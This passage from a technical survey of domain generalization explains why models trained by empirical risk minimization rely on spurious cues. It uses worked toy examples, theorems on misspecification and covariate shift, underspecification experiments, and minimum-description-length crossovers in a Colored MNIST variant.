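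Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, reach a similar result with more than one way to close the gap. They state openly the assumption about ambiguous images that Zhang and colleagues leave implicit. They also assume that the source domains together contain every value of the core factors. A predictor that is optimal on all source domains is then optimal everywhere if any one of the following also holds:

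- Its internal representation is invariant to the spurious factors.
- The source domains together contain every combination of core and spurious factors.
- It is also optimal on every altered version of the source data in which the alteration leaves the core factors intact, such as a change of background.

Full coverage is the only one of these that lets ordinary ERM succeed with no constraint and no altered data, but it requires a lot of data. Ten animals, twenty landscapes and five kinds of lighting already make 1,000 combinations, and photographs vary in many more ways than these. Vuong and colleagues add that nobody can verify these conditions from a limited number of source domains.

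They also call source optimality a necessary condition, which follows from their goal of finding a predictor that is optimal in every domain, including the source domains. The label-copy example has no such predictor.

### New values of the core features

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove that, in linear classification, the requirement that the source domain contain the target's core features can be unavoidable. In their model, the label depends on which side of a fixed hyperplane the core features lie, and noise then flips a fraction $q < 1/2$ of the labels. The learner receives an invertible linear mixture of core and spurious features. The best achievable worst-case error is $q$, but if the core features in the source domains are bounded and a gap separates the two classes, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee that error in every domain.

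This happens because a hyperplane in a gap can tilt without crossing any data. Suppose there are two core features, and in the source domain $z_1$ is either $-1$ or $+1$ while $z_2$ lies between $-1$ and $+1$. The rules "positive if $z_1 > 0$" and "positive if $z_1 + 0.5z_2 > 0$" then agree on every source example. They disagree at the new point $(1, -4)$, where the second sum is $-1$. In a target domain made up of such points, one of the two rules would be wrong on every example, apart from the noise. An algorithm might choose the correct rule by luck, but it cannot identify that rule from the source data.

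Both rules use only core features, so shortcuts don't cause the failure. A causally invariant classifier can still fail when the core features take new values.

Linear regression is different because its labels are numbers. If $Y = z_1$ plus noise, the average label in the same source domain changes with $z_1$ but not with $z_2$, which determines both coefficients. The model then correctly predicts 1 at $(1, -4)$. Ahuja and colleagues contrast their impossibility theorem with an earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues, which guarantees success in linear regression without limiting the values that features take in the target domain.

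That guarantee depends heavily on the relation staying linear outside the source support. Vuong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that deep networks trained by gradient descent cannot approximate a wide range of nonlinear functions beyond their training data, so the guarantee is unlikely to hold for such networks. It also requires sufficiently varied source domains. The altered example is a regression too, but $AB$ and $S$ are always equal in the source domain, so the data determine only the sum of their weights.

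### New values of the cue

Covering the core features is still not enough for ERM. Ahuja and colleagues show this with two binary features. The core feature $x_c$ is 0 or 1 and always equals the label, while the cue $x_s$ matches it with some probability above one half that differs between source domains. The classifier predicts label 1 if

$$w_c x_c + w_s x_s - \tfrac12 (w_c + w_s) \geq 0$$

With weights $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0.5$, the scores for the four possible inputs are as follows:

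| Core feature | Cue | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

All four predictions are correct, although the classifier gives the cue half as much weight as the core feature. Every classifier with $w_c > |w_s|$ makes no errors on these inputs, as in Li's model with a perfect core feature. But if the cue takes the value 5 while the core feature is 0, the score is $2.5 - 0.75 = 1.75$ and the prediction is wrong, as it is for any cue value of 1.5 or more. Only a classifier with $w_s = 0$ stays correct for every possible cue value.

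More source domains would not help, because the domains differ only in how often the cue matches the core feature, and every classifier in the set is perfect in all of them. The classifiers are tied in the number of errors, but a loss that rewards confidence, such as cross-entropy, distinguishes between them, and so does the path that gradient descent takes.

For both tasks, Ahuja and colleagues show whether ERM is guaranteed to reach the lowest possible worst-case error. The classification rows assume that the core features are bounded and that, where they are fully informative, they separate the classes cleanly.

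| Task | Core features | Feature values in the target domain | Is ERM guaranteed to succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Fully informative | New core values | No, and neither is any other algorithm |
| Classification | Fully informative | Familiar core values, new cue values | No |
| Classification | Fully informative | Only familiar combinations | Yes |
| Classification | Partially informative | Familiar core values | No |
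| Regression | Fully informative | Any | Yes |
| Regression | Partially informative | Any | No |

In the rows with partially informative features, ERM fails because using the cue lowers the source loss. In the second row the cue does not lower the loss, but ERM still fails because a predictor that uses it can have the same source loss as one that doesn't. Ahuja and colleagues propose breaking such ties by choosing the predictor whose output has the least entropy, a form of information bottleneck.

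### Identical training, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues asked whether predictors tie in this way in practical systems. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the source domain. They reasoned that if the loss itself favoured a shortcut, two identically trained models should have the same defect. An arbitrary choice such as the random seed could instead decide how the model behaves outside the source domain if several solutions are tied.

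One of their examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, case numbers grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the data determine only this rate. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. Under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second. The simulated epidemic follows the same equations as the model, so the model class is exactly right, but early data still cannot determine the forecast.

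Genetic risk scores have the same problem as the pair $AB$ and $S$, because many neighbouring variants occur together so consistently that a predictor could use one in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from UK data, each using a different selection of variants, one from each correlated cluster. The predictors' performance varied little on British test data but much more on people classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the best predictor on British data did little to identify one that worked well for the non-British group.

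For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photo collection, each with a different random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

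| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated ImageNet | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet with altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies were nearly indistinguishable on ordinary ImageNet photographs but varied up to twenty times as much on some altered ones. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

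Still, the spread between copies is small compared with the accuracy they all lose. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, and no seed came close to avoiding that drop, so most of the failure has some cause other than the seed. However, a small spread does not show that the source data determined the solution. In the altered example, every run of gradient descent from zero would reach the same weights of 0.25 and 0.25, so the runs would agree perfectly even though a safer predictor fits the source data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat variation between seeds as a conservative sign of underspecification.

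Their language experiments come closer to spurious features in the strict sense. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All the resulting models did about equally well on the standard test, where their scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. The researchers then had the models compare sentences about a profession, such as doctor, with the same sentences about a man or a woman, and measured how well the models' gender associations correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender far more than others despite almost identical test performance.

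### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts almost perfectly has learned the law behind its data. They simulated planets orbiting a sun under Newtonian mechanics and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. Its one-step squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

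Kepler could also predict orbits by fitting ellipses, without knowing about force. To test whether the transformer relied on the Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), Vafa and colleagues created 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of that state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each and examined how the copies generalised. A model that relied on the Newtonian state should give similar outputs for orbits with similar states. The fine-tuned copies often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

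They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The correct formula is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and none was correct. A simple nearest-neighbour method given the true state as input led to the correct law in all five samples.

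That comparison somewhat favours the nearest-neighbour method, which received the masses directly. A light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, so the transformer could hardly have inferred it from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the model two true force values from each test sequence, within which only the distance varied. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but the search still returned an incorrect law, $F \propto m_1 / e^{r}$.

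A small test of general language models gave a similar result. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, received 450 positions and ten force values for each of five solar systems, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions of the remaining values were poor.

Experiments by Vafa and colleagues suggest that models trained on moves from the board game Othello may learn which moves are legal instead of the full state of the board. Their transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong in places but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. Two such boards are interchangeable for predicting the next legal move, so training does little to make a model distinguish them. The models still learned something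 about the board, since pre-training on moves raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more tiles from 75% to 96%.

These tests use new tasks rather than new domains, in which the link between cue and label would change, and the model's orbit predictions remained excellent. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a very low prediction loss does not determine which quantities a model uses, and that the difference may appear only when the model is tested on a different task.

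*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply to this work, attributes the failure to the transformer's lack of general assumptions about space and time. It reports that three such assumptions are enough to induce the correct world model: nearby positions should have similar representations, motion should be continuous, and the next step should depend on the recent past. How much of the past the model receives controls which world model it learns. This makes sense because a model with a long history can fit the whole ellipse, whereas a model with only a few recent positions has to work out how the motion is changing, which is what Newton's law describes. Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a graph neural network recovered the law of gravitation after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. The two sides disagree about how much structure a designer has to add, but both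 accept that the plain transformer did not find the law by minimising its prediction loss.

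## Model classes that cannot express the causal relation

The epidemic model in the previous section contained the true equations, but early data did not determine the right parameters. A model class can also be misspecified, meaning it is too small to contain the true relation, and then no amount of data helps. The lowest-loss model in such a class may rely on a spurious feature even when the source data cover every possible input and the Bayes predictor ignores that feature.

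### Fitting a line to a curve

Suppose that $y = x^2$ exactly and that the model class contains only straight lines. If the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line with the lowest squared error is $x - 1/6$. If they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is $3x - 13/6$. The two lines differ only because the inputs lie in different ranges, since the relation between $x$ and $y$ is the same in both domains. At $x = 2$, the first line predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. If the class also included parabolas, minimising squared error would recover $x^2$ from either domain.

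In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) call a fitted quantity, such as a slope, well-specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. This condition is weaker than requiring the whole model to be correct. The slopes of a linear regression meet it whenever the average label is a linear function of the inputs, even if the noise is not Gaussian or varies in size. Buja and colleagues still expect most real data to violate the condition. They add that misspecification makes fitted slopes less stable. Two samples from the same domain can then give different slopes even if the labels contain no noise, because the samples contain different inputs.

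The line uses only $x$, the cause of $y$, so no spurious feature can affect it, but it still fails on new inputs. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) likewise point out in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* that a predictor using only the direct causes of the label has a worst-case guarantee only if the model class contains the Bayes predictor for those causes and the sample is large enough to find it.

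### A cue that stands in for a missing function

In the core-copy example, the average label for a given input is $0.5AB$. Functions of the form $a_0 + a_1A + a_2B + a_3S$ cannot multiply $A$ by $B$. The coins $A$ and $B$ are each uncorrelated with the label and with the cue, so their best weights are zero. The cue $S$ agrees with the label 70% of the time, which is a correlation of 0.4, and its best weight is also 0.4. The minimiser is therefore $0.4S$, which depends only on the cue and not on either of the inputs that determine the core feature.

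Its squared error is $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$ on the source domain. On the target domain, where the correlation is $-0.4$, the error is $1 + 2(0.4)(0.4) + 0.4^2 = 1.48$, which is worse than predicting zero for every input.

A standard identity for least squares separates this kind of reliance from the kind that an unrestricted model also has. Let $m$ be the average label given the core features, and $\hat m$ the best approximation to $m$ among the functions of the core features in the class. Let $\tilde S$ be the part of the cue that those same functions cannot predict. If the class adds a weight on $S$ to these functions, that weight is

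$$w_S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\tilde S\,(m - \hat m)] + \mathbb{E}[\tilde S\,(Y - m)]}{\mathbb{E}[\tilde S^2]}$$

The term with $m - \hat m$ measures how well the cue stands in for the part of the core relation that the class cannot express, and the term with $Y - m$ measures how much the cue adds about the label beyond the core features. For the linear class, $\hat m = 0$ and $\tilde S = S$. In the core-copy example the terms are 0.4 and 0, so the cue is only a proxy for $AB$. In the label-copy example they are 0.2 and 0.6, so the minimiser is $0.8S$.

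| Example | Functions in the class | Minimiser | Squared error, source / target | Accuracy, source / target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core-copy | Linear in $A$, $B$, $S$ | $0.4S$ | 0.84 / 1.48 | 70% / 30% |
| Core-copy | The same, plus $AB$ | $0.5AB$ | 0.75 / 0.75 | 75% / 75% |
| Label-copy | Linear in $A$, $B$, $S$ | $0.8S$ | 0.36 / 2.92 | 90% / 10% |
| Label-copy | The same, plus $AB$ | $0.714S + 0.214AB$ | 0.32 / 2.36 | 90% / 10% |
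| Either | Multiples of $AB$ only | $0.5AB$ | 0.75 / 0.75 | 75% / 75% |
| Either | Linear in $A$ and $B$ only | 0 | 1 / 1 | 50% / 50% |

Adding $AB$ to the class sets $m - \hat m$ to zero in both examples. This removes all the weight from the cue in the core-copy example, but only lowers it from 0.8 to 0.714 in the label-copy example. Enlarging a class therefore eliminates reliance on a cue that replaces a missing function, but not on one that has information of its own.

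The added function also has to be the right one. If the linear class gains the products $AS$ and $BS$ instead of $AB$, the core-copy minimiser is still $0.4S$.

*Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science* (2020) shows the proxy effect in a simulation that fits logistic regression and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, to data whose true relation changes gradually from linear to quadratic. As the relation becomes more curved, the logistic regression loses accuracy and attributes more of its predictions to an irrelevant feature, while XGBoost does neither. When the relation is almost linear, however, the logistic regression predicts better, even though its model class is smaller.

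A cue that stands in for a missing function can do harm even if it merely stops correlating with the core feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proves a general version of this. Let $h$ be a predictor and $\bar h$ its average over the spurious feature for given core features, both in the target domain. If the spurious feature adds no information there once the core features are known, then

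$$\mathbb{E}[(h-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar h-Y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar h)^2]$$

The last term is positive for any predictor that relies on the cue. If $S$ becomes a fair coin in the core-copy example, the average of $0.4S$ is zero and the error is $1 + 0.16 = 1.16$. When the cue reverses, as in the usual target domain, the two terms are 1.42 and 0.06. The last term badly understates the harm in this case because the averaged predictor, $-0.32AB$, has the wrong sign. The paper also concedes that the non-invariant features in its application do not fully meet the condition, since part of their information stays valid.

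### Telling misfit from a changed relation

In the core-copy example, $P(Y \mid A, B, S)$ is the same in the source and target domains. Only the mix of inputs changes, so this is pure covariate shift. But someone who fits a linear model to each domain gets $0.4S$ and $-0.4S$, and could easily mistake the shift for a reversal in the relation between cue and label, which does occur in the label-copy example.

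*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) tries to prevent this mistake when searching for the features whose relation to the label has changed. It adds two corrections to the source model, one shared by both domains and one for the target domain only, and penalises the shared correction less. Errors that the shared correction can explain then do not count as evidence of a changed relation. The approach assumes that part of the misfit is common to both domains, and it needs a rich enough set of functions for the corrections. In the core-copy example, the shared correction would have to include $AB$, because with a correction that is linear in the inputs, the method would still wrongly identify $S$ as a feature whose relation to the label has changed.

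### Maximum likelihood with a large enough class

Covariate shift is much less serious when the class contains the true relation. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that no algorithm can then do much better than maximum likelihood on the source data, which is ERM with log loss. With $n$ source examples and $d$ parameters, the excess loss on the target domain is, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, at most a constant times

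$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})\,\log(d/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target domains, which measure how steeply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. The inverse of $\mathcal{I}_S$ describes how uncertain the parameters remain after training, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ determines how much that uncertainty raises the loss on the target domain. A matching lower bound shows that the worst-case expected excess loss of any algorithm is at least of order $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})/n$. Maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal, meaning its worst case is as good as any algorithm's, up to constants and the logarithm.

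The result rests on several assumptions:

- The distribution of the label given the input is the same in both domains, and the parametric class contains it.
- The loss is smooth. Its slope and curvature on the sample are close to their averages over the domain, and its third derivative is bounded.
- The training loss has a single minimum. (Ge and colleagues relax this for one model where $\beta$ and $-\beta$ fit equally well.)
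- The sample exceeds a threshold that grows with the number of parameters.
- For the lower bound, both Fisher information matrices are positive definite and the excess loss is convex.

The domains may otherwise differ greatly. In linear regression with $d$ inputs that are standard Gaussian in the source domain, the target inputs can have any mean $\alpha$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The trace is then $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 d$, so a large shift only increases the number of examples needed.

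A logistic regression on $AB$ and $S$ is well-specified in the core-copy example. The trace is 2 if the domains are identical and 9.1 for the reversed target domain, so reaching the same excess loss there takes about 4.6 times as many examples. This is because $AB$ and $S$ usually agree in the source domain, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. If the cue is wrong only 1% of the time, the trace rises to 99. If it is never wrong, $\mathcal{I}_S$ has no inverse and the theorem no longer applies. This is the tied-predictor case from the previous section.

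Ge and colleagues argue that their setting suits modern machine learning because large models can express almost any relation. That supports the first assumption but puts the others in doubt. For logistic regression, their sample threshold grows with the fourth power of the number of parameters, although they say it may not be tight. In large networks, many parameter settings often compute the same function, so the Fisher information has no inverse. They leave models without these regularity conditions to future work, so the theorem does not show that ERM is optimal for deep networks.

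Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, reach a related conclusion without assuming a parametric model. They compare the source domain with an ideal domain free of spurious correlations. If only the distribution of inputs differs and both domains have the same support, the smallest set of features that keeps all the information about the label is the same in both. They link this to an earlier finding that the ERM solution is also the robust one under these conditions. That finding does not hold for the linear class in the core-copy example. An ideal domain where $S$ is a fair coin has the same support and the same relation between input and label, but the source minimiser is still $0.4S$. Their theorem is about the information in the data, so it applies only to a learner that can extract all of it.

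### Misspecification amplification

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much a slightly misspecified class can cost. They keep the average label $f^*(x)$ the same in both domains and let the inputs shift. Their bounds use the density ratio, which is how common an input is in the target domain divided by how common it is in the source domain. The largest value over all inputs is

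$$C_\infty = \sup_x \frac{d_{\text{test}}(x)}{d_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

In the core-copy example, inputs where $S$ and $AB$ disagree make up 10% of the source domain and 90% of the target domain. The target-to-source probability ratio is 9 for these inputs and 1/9 for all others, so $C_\infty = 9$.

Suppose that some function $\bar f$ in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of $f^*$ at every input. Its mean squared distance from $f^*$ is then at most $\varepsilon^2$ in any domain. ERM with unlimited data finds a function that is at least as close on the source domain. Moving to the target domain can multiply the contribution of each input by at most $C_\infty$, which gives a bound of $C_\infty\varepsilon^2$. For a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ and $n$ examples, the full bound is of order

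$$C_\infty\,\varepsilon^2 + C_\infty\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}$$

More data shrinks the second term but not the first. Amortila and colleagues call the factor $C_\infty$ in the first term misspecification amplification.

They prove that ERM can do this badly, using a class of only two functions. For example, let $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C_\infty = 25$, and let the target domain be a region that contains 4% of the source inputs. The first function is off by 0.1 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.01 in both domains. The second is correct outside the region and off by 0.49 inside it. Its source error is $0.04 \times 0.49^2 = 0.0096$, so ERM selects it, but its target error is 0.24, which is 24 times that of the first function.

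The linear minimiser in the core-copy example concentrates its errors in the same way. The gap between $0.4S$ and $0.5AB$ is 0.1 when $S$ and $AB$ agree and 0.9 when they disagree, so the mean squared gap is 0.09 in the source domain and 0.73 in the target domain. The constant zero is off by 0.5 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.25 in both domains, and no other function in the linear class has a smaller maximum error.

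*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), which builds on this work to choose training examples for Bayesian models, splits the target error into parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(f - \bar f)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)(f - \bar f)]$$

With $f = 0.4S$ and $\bar f = 0$, the squared terms add up to 0.41 in each domain. The cross term is $-0.32$ in the source domain and $+0.32$ in the target domain, so the cue offsets the missing function where the correlation holds and adds to the error where the correlation reverses.

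Amortila and colleagues also propose disagreement-based regression, which avoids amplification without any information about the target domain. It compares each candidate $f$ with every other function $g$ in the class, but only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold $\tau$. It then picks the candidate whose worst comparison is best. With $\tau = 0.3$ in the numerical example, the method ignores inputs outside the small region, where the two functions differ by only 0.1, and picks the function that is off by 0.1 everywhere. Its target error is of order $\varepsilon^2$, with no factor $C_\infty$.

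This protection helps little if the class is badly misspecified. The benchmark is the function in the class with the smallest maximum error. For the linear class in the core-copy example, that function is the constant zero, so avoiding amplification there means ignoring the inputs.

An older remedy is to weight each source example by its density ratio. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, shows that these weights are asymptotically optimal when a parametric model is misspecified. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, show that a misspecified nonparametric model also needs weighting to find its best approximation for the target domain. But weighting requires knowing about the target inputs, and *Estimating Unbounded Density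 Ratios* (2025) cites evidence that estimated weights can be unstable even for seemingly minor shifts.

Weighting also does not make a predictor invariant. In the core-copy example, it changes the linear minimiser from $0.4S$ to $-0.4S$. Accuracy on the target domain rises from 30% to 70%, but the model now relies on the opposite shortcut and would fail on the source domain.

### Architectures that cannot read the cue

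A designer can also restrict a class on purpose. The class of multiples of $AB$ is the only one in the table that gives 75% accuracy in both domains of the label-copy example, because its predictors cannot use $S$. *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* (2022) generalises this. If someone knows the function $g$ that extracts the causal features from an input, fitting functions of $g(X)$ on a single source domain is enough to find a predictor with the lowest worst-case loss, though for photographs, finding $g$ would be most of the problem.

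Knowing a transformation that should not matter is more realistic. *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* (Mouli and Ribeiro, 2021) considers finite groups of transformations, such as rotating an image by quarter turns, swapping its colour channels or reordering a sequence. A simple way to make a network invariant to such a group is to average its output over all transformed versions of the input. If the group contains every swap of the red, green and blue channels, a red digit and an otherwise identical green digit always get the same output.

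For Colored MNIST, such a network could not use the shortcut, and the label noise would limit it to 75% accuracy in every domain. Standard greyscale conversion may not be enough to remove the shortcut, because it gives green about twice the weight of red, so a green digit comes out brighter than a red one and a network could still recover the colour. Removing colour also would not stop a cow detector from recognising grass by its texture.

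Forcing an invariance can also destroy information about the label. For example, a network that ignores half-turns confuses 6 with 9. Mouli and Ribeiro therefore propose starting with every invariance on a list of known candidates and dropping only those that the training data contradict. Their approach assumes that whoever collected the data varied the things that matter. If all the photographs are upright, the learner treats orientation as irrelevant.

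That assumption helps with variation missing from the source data, but not with a cue that correlates with the label. In Mouli and Ribeiro's data model, the irrelevant transformation is chosen independently of everything that determines the label. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label, so the training data would appear to contradict invariance to colour. The designer has to know that this correlation will not hold outside the training data and forbid the model from using colour.

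Sometimes even data from the target domain are not enough to decide whether to exclude a cue. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) simulates a choice between predicting from a variable $C_2$ alone and predicting from both $C_2$ and $X$. Including $X$ is better when the domains differ in a third variable, $C_1$, which neither predictor uses, but excluding it is better when $X$ itself shifts by a large amount. In two pairs of simulated shifts, these two kinds of change produce the same distribution of inputs. The paper's method uses the inputs to select a predictor, so it chooses each predictor as often under one kind of shift as under the other, and its error falls between those of the two fixed predictors.

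An architecture can favour the core relation without excluding others. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) proves that a network is more robust to distribution shift if its structure aligns with the invariant correlation in the data. A network is aligned when its computation resembles the steps of the task, so that each part only has to learn a simple function. For example, a unit that multiplies its inputs would align with $AB$. This helps when the alternative is a proxy for $AB$, but a network with such a unit could still use $S$ in the label-copy example. Penalties on large weights also act as a soft limit on the class.

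### What invariance requires of an architecture

Zhang and colleagues stress that causal invariance constrains a model's capacity or architecture as well as its parameters. However, almost any architecture can satisfy the invariance condition alone, because constant predictors satisfy it and even the class of functions linear in $A$, $B$ and $S$ includes constant predictors.

The remark makes more sense for invariant predictors that are also useful. In the toy data set of stars and moons from Geirhos and colleagues, a linear classifier on pixels must put the same weight on every pixel to give the same output wherever a given shape appears, so it can measure only total brightness. It could separate moons from stars by size, but recognising shapes in any position requires a nonlinear classifier.

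Zhang and colleagues' theorem also requires the source loss to be the lowest possible over architectures, not just over the parameters of one architecture. In the core-copy example, the lowest-loss function linear in $A$, $B$ and $S$ is $0.4S$, which is not invariant, and the only invariant functions in that class are constants. A class must contain the true relation between the core features and the label for one of its members to be invariant and also have the lowest possible source loss over architectures. The class can still include the cue $S$, because the minimiser gives $S$ no weight once $AB$ is added to the linear class in the example.

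## How data quantity and regularisation limit the features a model uses

Training can return a different predictor even when the model class contains the invariant one. In the core-copy example, the rule "output $AB$" is right on 75% of source examples and "output $S$" on 70%, so with unlimited data, minimising error would select "output $AB$" over "output $S$". But in a sample of ten examples, "output $S$" fits the labels at least as well about 54% of the time. With 100 examples, this happens less than 10% of the time.

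A model's effective capacity is the complexity of function it reaches in practice. It depends on the model's size, the amount of data, regularisation (penalties that discourage complicated solutions or large weights) and training. A network with millions of weights can therefore behave like a much simpler model and fail to learn a relation that its model class can represent.

### The cost of a rule in bits

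*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression. In its setup, a sender has to transmit $N$ labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a predictor $p$, then uses it to encode the labels. A label to which the predictor gave probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, so better predictions shorten the encoded labels.

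The first part is short only for a few predictors. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, at most $2^k$ predictors can have a description of $k$ bits or fewer. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the predictor with the shortest total message. If $L(p)$ is the length of the predictor's description, the expected total is

$$L(p) + N\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\big] = L(p) + N\,\big(H + D(p)\big)$$

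As before, $H$ is the entropy of the label given the input and $D(p)$ is the average KL divergence, here in excess bits per label. Since $H$ is the same for every predictor, the learner minimises $L(p) + N\,D(p)$. Dividing by $N$ gives the excess log loss plus a penalty of $L(p)/N$, which shrinks as $N$ grows. The penalty determines which predictor the learner chooses when data are scarce, but with enough data the learner behaves like ERM on the full model class.

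### Two crossovers

Take a simple rule with cost $L_1$ and excess $D_1$, and a more complex rule that predicts better, so $L_2 > L_1$ and $D_2 < D_1$. The complex rule gives the shorter message when $L_2 + N D_2 < L_1 + N D_1$, which means

$$N > \frac{L_2 - L_1}{D_1 - D_2}$$

Marty and colleagues apply this comparison twice. A simple shortcut competes with a robust rule that uses only core features, and the robust rule competes with a complex rule that also exploits cues specific to each domain. The following costs are invented to show the arithmetic:

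| Rule | Model cost (bits) | Excess bits per label | Total at $N=1{,}000$ | Total at $N=50{,}000$ | Total at $N=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.20 | 300 | 10,100 | 200,100 |
| Robust rule | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | 3,500 | 51,000 |
| Complex rule | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The learner switches from the shortcut to the robust rule at $N_{\min} = 900/0.15 = 6{,}000$ examples, and from the robust rule to the complex one at $N_{\max} = 19{,}000/0.05 = 380{,}000$. Between these sizes it uses only the core features. Increasing the data beyond $N_{\max}$ makes it less robust.

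Such a window does not always exist. If the robust rule needed more than 15,025 bits, the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the complex rule at 99,500 examples. The window also disappears if the shortcut needs fewer bits and predicts better than the robust rule, as in the label-copy example, where the cue is a single input and agrees with the label more often than $AB$ does.

If the core features are fully informative, as in the core-copy example, the robust rule has no excess loss, so $N_{\max}$ is infinite and more data can only help. In that example, using $AB$ instead of $S$ saves 0.070 bits per label, so if the product takes 100 more bits to describe, the learner needs about 1,400 examples before it switches. A more accurate cue delays the switch. If the cue is wrong only 1% of the time, the saving falls to 0.0078 bits per label and the learner needs about 12,800 examples.

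### Digits, colours and watermarks

To test the prediction, Marty and colleagues built a variant of Colored MNIST from 280,000 images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest. Each image belonged to one of two environments with opposite links between colour and label, so red meant "5 or more" in one and "below 5" in the other. In some experiments, the right-hand column of pixels also contained a watermark, a random pattern of 32 black or white pixels drawn from a bank of patterns specific to the image's environment.

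The first experiment had no watermarks and no label noise. Three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone predicted 75% of the labels, while the digit predicted all of them. The second experiment used equal numbers of images from both environments, which made colour useless by itself, and flipped 15% of the labels, which limited the digit to 85% accuracy. Each environment had its own 50 watermark patterns, so a network that memorised all 100 could identify the environment, use it to interpret the colour, and predict every label.

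The researchers trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on samples of different sizes. They then shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. In the first experiment, the networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on digits when they were plentiful. In the second, the networks relied on digits most at intermediate sample sizes, then shifted to the watermarks as the samples grew. Both changes occurred close to the predicted crossovers.

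Marty and colleagues also varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermark patterns. When colour was less reliable, networks stopped using it with fewer examples, and when digits were noisier, they switched to watermarks earlier. More patterns delayed that switch, as the formula predicts (one figure caption says "earlier", which contradicts the text). Across all configurations, the predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.976.

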